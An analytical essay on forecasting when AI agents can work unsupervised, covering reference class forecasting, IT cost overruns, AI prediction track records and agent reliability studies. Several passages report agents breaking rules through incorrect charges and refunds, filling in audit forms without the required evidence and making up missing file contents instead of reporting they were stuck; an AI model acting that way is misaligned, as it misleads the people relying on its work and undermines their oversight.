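Reference class forecasting turns Kahneman's question into a procedure for predicting a project's outcome from the results of similar finished projects instead of from the project's own plan. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first three steps below, and Kahneman and Tversky's version includes the fourth.

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough to give useful statistics but similar enough to the new project.
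2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how many projects ran late and by how much.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.
4. Adjust for what is special about the project, but only as far as such details have predicted outcomes in the past.

The last step has a simple formula:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{class average} + \rho\,(\text{first guess} - \text{class average})$$

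Here $\rho$ is the correlation between past guesses and outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies. If the curriculum team's guess of two years had been as informative as the editor's, the same formula would have given about 4.6 years. That is still far too short, so their guess should probably have been given even less weight.

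Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. One reason to use them is that forecasting errors persist. Flyvbjerg found that construction costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, with no improvement in 70 years. If poor data had caused these errors, forecasts should have been too high as well as too low, and the errors should have shrunk as the data improved. He attributes them to optimism and to deliberate misrepresentation by people competing for funds. An AI company announcing a date could be too optimistic or deliberately misleading, while a forecasting panel has less reason to mislead anyone.

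### What IT budgets show

Software projects are a closer match to AI agents than railways are. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares final cost with budget for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had expected, but large overruns raised the average to 1.8 times the budget. Their *Author's clarification* (2023) reports that 1,870 projects went over budget, and that 495 of those cost more than twice as much as planned.

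The largest overruns roughly follow a power law. For a final cost of $x$ times the budget, with $x$ above 2, the counts and the fitted curve together give

$$P(\text{cost ratio} > x) \approx 0.106\,\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

Suppose a company budgets $10 million for a new IT system and has no special reason to expect better or worse results than usual.

| Final cost | Chance of exceeding it | Basis |
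|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40% | Count of projects |
| $20 million | 11% | Count of projects |
| $40 million | 4% | Fitted curve |
| $100 million | 1.3% | Fitted curve |

The company will probably stay within its budget. But its expected cost is $18 million, because projects that more than double their budgets cost, on average, almost nine times as much as planned. The company would have to set aside about $36 million to be 95% sure of having enough money, and about $120 million to be 99% sure. Even that may be too little, since there were more overruns above tenfold than the fitted curve predicts.

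These budgets therefore don't show systematic underestimation, since overruns and underruns were about equally common. But the underestimates were much larger than the overestimates.

The real record is probably worse than these figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on canceled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached shared their records. They also measured cost, but not whether the finished system did everything its buyers wanted. A project can stay within budget by dropping the hardest features, but an agent without those features wouldn't be fully autonomous.

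In IT projects with the worst cost overruns, schedules slip less than budgets. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) studied 1,355 public IT projects and found that the typical one had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) found that one project in six was an extreme outlier. On average, these outliers cost three times their budget but took only about 70% longer than planned. A forecaster could make a similar mistake about AI and underestimate the work required by far more than the time.

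### Predictions of human-level AI

Early predictions of human-level AI were far too early. *Timeline of AI timelines* includes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In the same year, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

People tend to predict that human-level AI is about the same number of years away, no matter when they make the prediction. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 predictions going back to the 1950s and found that people most often expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

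Both comparisons have problems. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the finding about experts to a spreadsheet column that had been misread as showing who was an expert, when it recorded how people had made their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 36% overall. The predictions do cluster in that range, but only modestly, since nearly two thirds of them fall outside it.

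The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose people have always split their predictions evenly between 10, 20 and 30 years ahead. After 15 years, only the 10-year predictions can have failed. Failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines than average, even if the way people predict never changes. If failed predictions instead resemble the full set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

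AI Impacts also compared the predictions directly and found similar distributions before and after 2000. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, but an early survey of 63 people had a median of 50 years. People who keep giving the same interval as decades pass may not be learning much from events, but the interval will eventually be right if human-level AI ever arrives. Someone who said "15 to 25 years" in 2010 was predicting 2025–2035, which could still be correct.

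### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Most recent forecasts of AI capability have instead been too late. Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

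Some of Todd's own forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the other panelists expected even less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

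Almost nobody foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median answer was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a less pessimistic forecast, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

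Todd gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as trivial, although it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Many of these forecasts failed because of the same 2024 speedup, so a dozen of them are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a dozen independent errors would be.

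Some older evidence points to the same bias, however. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

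Some capability forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, but the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews older milestone forecasts by AI experts and reports that six were too early and six too late.

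Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for past errors. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and raised it to over 100 hours.

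But in November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, so the January forecast looks close and the correction much too high. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the old suite's 19 longest tasks at least once but only four reliably, and Cotra doubted that METR could build a test able to measure horizons through the end of the year.

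### Does it matter whether a person checks the work?

Forecasters may tend to underestimate how quickly AI's test scores will rise but expect AI to work without people sooner than it does. The table compares some forecasts of both kinds, along with forecasts of how widely people will use AI and how it will affect the economy.

| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
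| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April | Too slow |
| A major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
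| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters | None yet | None yet, according to Todd | About right |
| AI replaces radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton | By 2021 | Missed | Too early |
| Agents join the workforce | Sam Altman | 2025 | Missed | Too early |
| Machines can do any human work | Simon | By 1985 | Missed | Too early |

Whether people stay involved fits the table better than a simple split between tests and the real world, since AI's revenue and its use at work also grew faster than forecasters expected. A company can pay for an AI model and use it for more tasks each month while a person still checks everything, whereas replacing radiologists means removing that person.

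The employment forecasts offer the fairest comparison, because many of the same people forecast both AI capabilities and employment. They underestimated what AI would be able to do but were right that it wouldn't yet have large effects on jobs. If they had known in early 2025 how capable the models would become, many would probably have predicted larger effects and been wrong. This is some evidence that the gap between what AI can do and the work it does independently is larger than forecasters expect, although employment also changes slowly for reasons unrelated to reliability.

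The rest of the comparison is weaker because surveys and panels made most of the forecasts that were too late, while famous individuals made the ones that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four of them as missed. The misses included the forecasts by Hinton and Altman, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Amodei's and Musk's forecasts don't require AI to work unsupervised, so these forecasters may be too optimistic about AI in general.

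As AI Impacts pointed out, the older predictions that have already failed are mostly the ones with early dates, because the later ones can't be scored yet. If someone predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists by 2040, for example, nobody can yet say whether they were right. Forecasts of a test score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because the score can turn out either higher or lower than forecast. Some people were also too pessimistic about unsupervised work, such as those who thought that driverless taxis would never match human drivers on ordinary city streets.

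Few forecasts about agents at work have been scored. The best known is Altman's, about agents joining the workforce, but it is weak evidence on whether forecasts of full autonomy have been too early or too late, because an agent could be said to join the workforce with or without a supervisor. OpenAI met its goal for an AI research intern on schedule, but the intern works under human direction.

Another example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario scored lowest on how much AI speeds up AI research. One of its authors commented on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this speedup directly, and that the score was low mostly because the team had changed its estimate of the starting value. So even a forecast that came closer to measuring useful work didn't produce a clear result.

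The difference between supervised and unsupervised work probably explains some of the disagreement between the track records. But too few forecasts of unsupervised work have been scored to show how large the difference is, or whether it would remain if the same people forecast both.

### Which class do general agents belong to?

Kahneman and Tversky noted that forecasters usually have to choose among several reference classes. A broad class gives better statistics but includes projects that have little in common with the new one. A narrow class contains more similar projects, but there may be few of them, and the new project may fall outside the range they cover.

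Suppose a company plans to have an agent do a whole office's work unsupervised in three years. The table applies the average delay in each class, or the range of delays, to that plan.

| Reference class | Actual time compared with forecast | Three years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Public IT projects | 1.24 times | 3.7 years |
| The sixth of IT projects with extreme overruns | About 1.7 times | 5 years |
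| 106 software projects at one company | 2 times | 6 years |
| AI company leaders' recent forecasts | 1 to 3 times | 3–9 years |
| Brin's and Musk's driverless-car promises | 1.6 and 5 times | 5 and 15 years |
| Todd's FrontierMath forecast | Less than a quarter | Under 9 months |

The third row comes from an earlier study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite. The last row is an extreme case. Todd expected models to score 97% in 2030, and they almost reached that in about a year. The choice of class can therefore change the answer by a factor of twenty.

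None of these classes fits well. Most IT projects use known methods to build a system that somebody has specified, while nobody knows exactly what an unsupervised agent for a whole office would need. A program can check the answers to FrontierMath questions, but it often can't check office work. Driverless cars are the closest match for the problem of removing the person, but few companies have managed it.

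A good reference class should also include abandoned projects. The curriculum expert's most important information may have been that 40% of similar teams never finished. Leaving out failures makes the projects in any class look faster and cheaper than they were, and the IT data leave them out. If a project is still unfinished after ten years, a forecaster can at least count it as taking more than ten.

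Full autonomy may not belong to any reference class, because no one has ever completed a project of that kind. Kahneman and Tversky considered some forecasts "essentially unique", such as when someone would find a cure for leukemia. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes outside all historical precedent. The method therefore can't rule out that general agents will arrive much sooner than anything comparable has.

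New products may differ too much for a forecaster to compare their costs. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed using planners' percentage errors, which are easier to compare. The table similarly uses the ratio of actual to forecast time. This ratio makes the classes comparable but doesn't show which one is right.

Forecasters will have better data on narrower kinds of work. Weather forecasters judge their own uncertainty well because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn the result. If hundreds of companies introduce agents to handle refunds or review code, forecasters could learn how long companies usually take to get from a first trial to unsupervised use, and how many give up. Those results would help them forecast the next refund agent, but would be much less useful for forecasting a system that does every job in an office.

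Until then, knowing the details of a project doesn't justify much extra confidence. If forecasters' guesses in some field have a correlation $\rho$ with the outcomes, and the outcomes are roughly normally distributed, the range for a single project should be $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as wide as the range for the whole class. A correlation of 0.4 makes it only 8% narrower. People usually narrow it far more. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but typically more than a quarter of the answers fell outside them.

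## Do agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University found that two years of large gains in agents' accuracy, or average success rate, brought only small gains in reliability. Studies of newer models also found that agents often fail at tasks they can do, but that some of the latest models are becoming much steadier. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. If reliability starts to rise as fast, companies could soon stop checking agents' work.

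### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers measure consistency by giving an agent the same task several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) groups tasks by whether an agent always, sometimes or never solves them. The average success rate doesn't show how many tasks are in each group.

If an agent has a chance $p$ of succeeding at a task, and its tries are independent, then in $k$ tries

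$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

Pass@k is the average chance, across a test's tasks, that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the average chance that it succeeds every time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always solves the same 60% of tasks, so it scores 60% on both measures. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so in five tries it succeeds at least once on 99% of tasks but every time on only 8%. Real agents usually fall somewhere in between. On τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

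Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $p_t$ of its runs at task $t$, its score over $T$ tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

| Successes in five runs | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The formula scores constant failure the same as constant success because it is meant to measure consistency separately from capability. An agent can therefore improve and still score lower. Suppose an old agent always passes two of ten tasks and always fails the other eight, so its score is 1. Its replacement always passes six tasks and passes each of the other four in three runs out of five. The average success rate has risen from 20% to 84%, and the share of tasks passed every time has tripled, but outcome consistency has fallen to 0.62.

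### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then rephrased the instructions, made some tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats and field names. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. An AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

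| Group | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent always passes or always fails a given task |
| | Types of action | It uses the same mix of actions each time |
| | Order of actions | It takes them in a similar order |
| | Resources | Its cost and running time vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | It succeeds as often when tools fail |
| | Environment | It succeeds as often when data formats change |
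| | Prompts | It succeeds as often when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | It succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it is 80% sure of |
| | Discrimination | It is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | Its confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | It rarely breaks a rule |
| | Harm severity | It does little damage when it does break one |

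The overall reliability index averages the first three group scores, using the Brier score for predictability. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### What improved and what didn't

The index rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes steady behavior easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

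Calibration clearly improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, didn't improve reliably. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated, and in some recent models it got worse. The main text reports a general improvement on τ-bench, but in the detailed results, most models' confidence carried no useful information about which answers were right.

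Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with an 80% success rate, scored 0.54. An agent with success rate $a$ that gave $a$ as its confidence after every task would get a Brier score of $1-a(1-a)$, or 0.84 at 80%. By that calculation, 12 of the 15 agents, including the three most accurate, would have scored higher by always giving their own success rate than they did by judging each task.

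The agents handled failed tools and changed data formats well, and most scores were already close to the maximum. They varied more in how well they handled reworded requests. On GAIA, rewording could lead an agent to run a different web search, and several models did much worse as a result.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violations. An agent with a high safety score can still create a lot of work for a supervisor. One agent on the tracker scored 0.97 for safety but broke a rule in about 6% of tasks. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so infrequent violations like this agent's barely lower it, even when they are moderately severe.

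Rabanser and colleagues report that consistency improved least. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can attempt a task in more ways.

The formula for outcome consistency may explain part of this. The tracker's least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest, presumably because it fails most tasks on every attempt. The four agents above it are the four most accurate. The lowest consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time. So consistency may fall as an agent goes from never solving tasks to sometimes solving them, then rise as it starts to solve them every time.

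### How strong is the evidence of a plateau?

Two tests are a narrow basis for a conclusion about agents in general, and each of the 26 τ-bench tasks counts for almost 4% of that test's score. The team also used only one scaffold for each test, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, and a different scaffold could change the results. Where they could, they switched off the random sampling that models normally use to choose words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

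The team did choose its metrics before running the experiments, to avoid picking ones that suited its conclusion. It also corrected two problems in the earlier version of the study. The old formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, and the old GAIA setup let agents find the answers in a file or online. The team says the general trend remained after these changes.

The index itself is a bigger problem. A third of it is robustness, which had little room to rise because it was already near its maximum for most agents. The comparison with accuracy also depends on whether it measures gains or remaining shortfalls. From the lowest-ranked agent on the tracker to the highest, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, while the index rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the failure rate falls by 70%, and the index's distance from a perfect score falls by 58%. Reliability still lags when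 measured by shortfalls, but by much less. The individual metrics, particularly the weak discrimination scores, are better evidence because they don't depend on how the index is weighted.

### Newer models on repeated tasks

Three studies from August and September 2026 tested newer models or more models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks.

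| Study | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 20 | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69.2% | 44.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 65.8% | 31.1% |

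The step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence against a plateau. The average success rate rose by 12 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved every time rose by 35 points. Astra also does well on Princeton's measure, outcome consistency. This measure depends only on the average success rate and its spread across tasks, so the standard errors that Li and colleagues report are enough to calculate it. It is about 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.86 for Astra, even though GPT-5.4 had the higher average. The measure counts repeated failure as consistency, so Astra's score partly reflects tasks it consistently fails.

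Kimi-K3, an open model from China, has almost the same average score as Astra, but there are far fewer tasks that it solves on every attempt. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' argument that accuracy and reliability need to be measured separately. The two Claude models in the audit study also have similar averages and differ more in consistency, but the difference in consistency is only six tasks.

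Huang and colleagues also show that a failed attempt can contain a lot of good work. Opus 5.5 met 96% of the grading criteria on average, but met all of them in only 69% of its attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5% of them. It did so on 44%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Such concentration makes an agent easier to manage if somebody can identify those tasks in advance.

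The third study's findings on model size conflict with Princeton's. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involved sending requests to online services. For the leading models, the share of tasks completed in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate, while for the small GPT-5.4 mini it was 26.3 points below. However, these tasks were close to a best case, because the leading models already averaged almost 90% and accurate error messages or documentation contained everything the agents needed to know.

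Wan and colleagues also found that success rates on long tasks were higher than the simple $p^n$ calculation predicts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which implies that it would pass 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. This is partly because the grading skipped some intermediate steps, and partly because a model that does well early in a chain tends to keep doing well.

The agents were much worse at recognizing that they were stuck. On the 20-step chains that at least one model had solved, only seven of 219 failed runs ended with the agent asking for clarification or reporting that it couldn't continue. The auditors who reviewed agents' work for Huang and colleagues similarly found that when the required evidence was missing, agents sometimes filled in the form with whatever they had, when they should have noted that they couldn't carry out the procedure.

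Consistency also depends on the kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on tasks where the right decision was to stop. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on those tasks, more consistent on tasks where it should go ahead, and never successful on 18 tasks that called for a change of course. An agent can therefore look dependable in a trial that contains mostly one kind of decision but be erratic in a job that contains several.

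Making a model reliable at a task it sometimes completes may be easier than teaching it one it can't do at all. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, solved 89% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 11% every time. Because it already solves most of these tasks occasionally, its developers can reward the successful attempts until they become more common. When Li and colleagues trained it this way, its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the share of tasks a model solves at least once neither predicts nor limits what it can do after training.

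### Could enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that raising accuracy is enough to make agents consistent only at the limit, where they never fail. Current agents are far from perfect, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until agents are perfect, accuracy alone doesn't show how predictable their failures are.

The point about harder tests is a weak reply to a company that needs an agent for a particular job, such as handling refund requests, because the job doesn't get harder when benchmarks do. On a fixed job, consistency must eventually rise with accuracy. If an agent succeeds in 99% of its attempts, with five attempts per task, it must have passed all five attempts on at least 95% of the tasks. At 80%, it could have failed every task once.

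How accurate an agent has to be depends on how much damage a failure does. In *New Paper*, a post about an early version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that high-stakes autonomous work requires three to five nines, or 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable within three years if the index kept rising in a straight line, but, like Karpathy, they expect each further nine to be about as hard as the last. Consistency can improve faster than their early results suggested, as it did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Even so, Astra succeeded on every attempt at fewer than half of Li and colleagues' tasks, well short of the 90% needed for the first nine.

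## How much of the progress on tests carries over to real work?

All of these reliability results come from tests, and researchers pick test tasks partly because they are easy to score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of five ways its original tasks differed from real ones. A program scored every task, so agents rarely needed to make value judgments. Agents didn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, and they seldom had to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruined the task, and the agent's surroundings changed little unless the agent changed them.

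METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and none of the models it tested in early 2025 succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded version of the test as nearly saturated, so current models must be solving many of the messy tasks too. All of METR's tasks were still self-contained, though, while most human projects that last for months require collaboration. METR therefore can't say what a three-year time horizon would mean. An AI with one might be able to do a person's job alone, or it might need regular feedback from a manager to complete a three-year project.

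### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished, without human intervention, real research tasks that its staff gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports results for two task lengths.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

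The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs down to 25% for complex code that serves finished models.

OpenAI's September report describes how it made its earlier estimates. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures also leave them out, they probably overstate the agents' success rate, because tasks with no clear outcome tend to need the most judgment. Suppose 60 of every 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of those. If they succeed at only 25% of the other 40, their true success rate is about 38%. But agents may have succeeded, with a hint from a person, at some of the tasks that count against them.

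Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and their choices changed during the year. Suppose they delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where agents succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 30% to 52%, even though the agents are no better at either task.

It isn't clear which way this effect went at OpenAI. Agents' work on monitoring runs grew notably between January and August, which would have raised the average, but researchers also delegated more high-level work, which would have lowered it. OpenAI could settle the question by running March's models on October's tasks. Much of the rise is probably real, since the models also improved greatly on tests in those months, and only a drastic change in the mix of tasks could double the success rate by itself.

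The four figures in the table also show roughly how fast the agents' time horizon grew. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of the tasks they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting the kind of S-shaped curve METR uses to each month's two figures gives a doubling time of three to five months, for success rates between 23% and 46%. That is close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on tests.

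The same curves show hardly any growth at an 80% success rate, with a time horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These figures are rough because they come from extending the curves from tasks that take hours down to tasks that take minutes. Still, agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much better at dependably finishing short ones, which matters more for unsupervised work.

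### Is there a thirtyfold gap?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is far less capable in real work than the best-known charts imply. Naam estimated 80% time horizons from data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google, then compared them with METR-style time horizons converted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

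| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Benchmark scores of the best models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies that the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal also gives 9 minutes for Google, but an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. If these numbers are right, AI models that can do a day's work on a test can't be trusted with more than about 15 minutes of office work, even if they are only required to succeed 80% of the time.

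One of Naam's three objections to this comparison is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure to use. This is a serious problem for the last row of the table. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is almost as long as the longest 50% horizon that METR reported in November, and 80% horizons are usually three to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The best models' 80% horizon was therefore probably between 4.5 and 9 hours, which is 22 to 45 times OpenAI's internal figure rather than 133 times. The ratio of 33 falls within that range, so this objection doesn't weaken it much.

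The conversion may also exaggerate how fast the gap is growing. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled between June and October. Even if the horizon at work hadn't grown at all, the benchmark-based horizon would have had to double about every two and a half months, which is considerably faster than METR's measured trend.

Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, its lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's models on tests with the same models at work. To close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic would also need a lead of about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's pace, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved almost the same share of Li and colleagues' business tasks every time.

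It is still possible that Anthropic's test results carry over to real work better than its rivals' do, but outsiders can't check because the company hasn't published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The strongest of the three objections is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. A file may be missing, or the request may contradict itself. If a fraction $u$ of tasks is impossible and an agent succeeds at a fraction $s$ of the rest, its measured success rate is

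$$\text{measured success} = (1-u)\,s$$

If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to score 80%. If 20% are impossible, it has to succeed at all the others, and if more than 20% are impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. On the half-life model, 10% impossible tasks would cut the measured 80% horizon about in half, and 15% would cut it to about a quarter. The cut would be larger if success falls more gradually with task length, as OpenAI's figures suggest. So impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap, but for all of it only if they were close to a fifth of what people delegate, and nobody has published that share.

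Real work also includes impossible tasks. A good employee who notices that a file is missing asks for it, but the agents in Wan and colleagues' long tests almost never asked when they got stuck. Fair scoring would count asking as a success and making up the file's contents as a failure.

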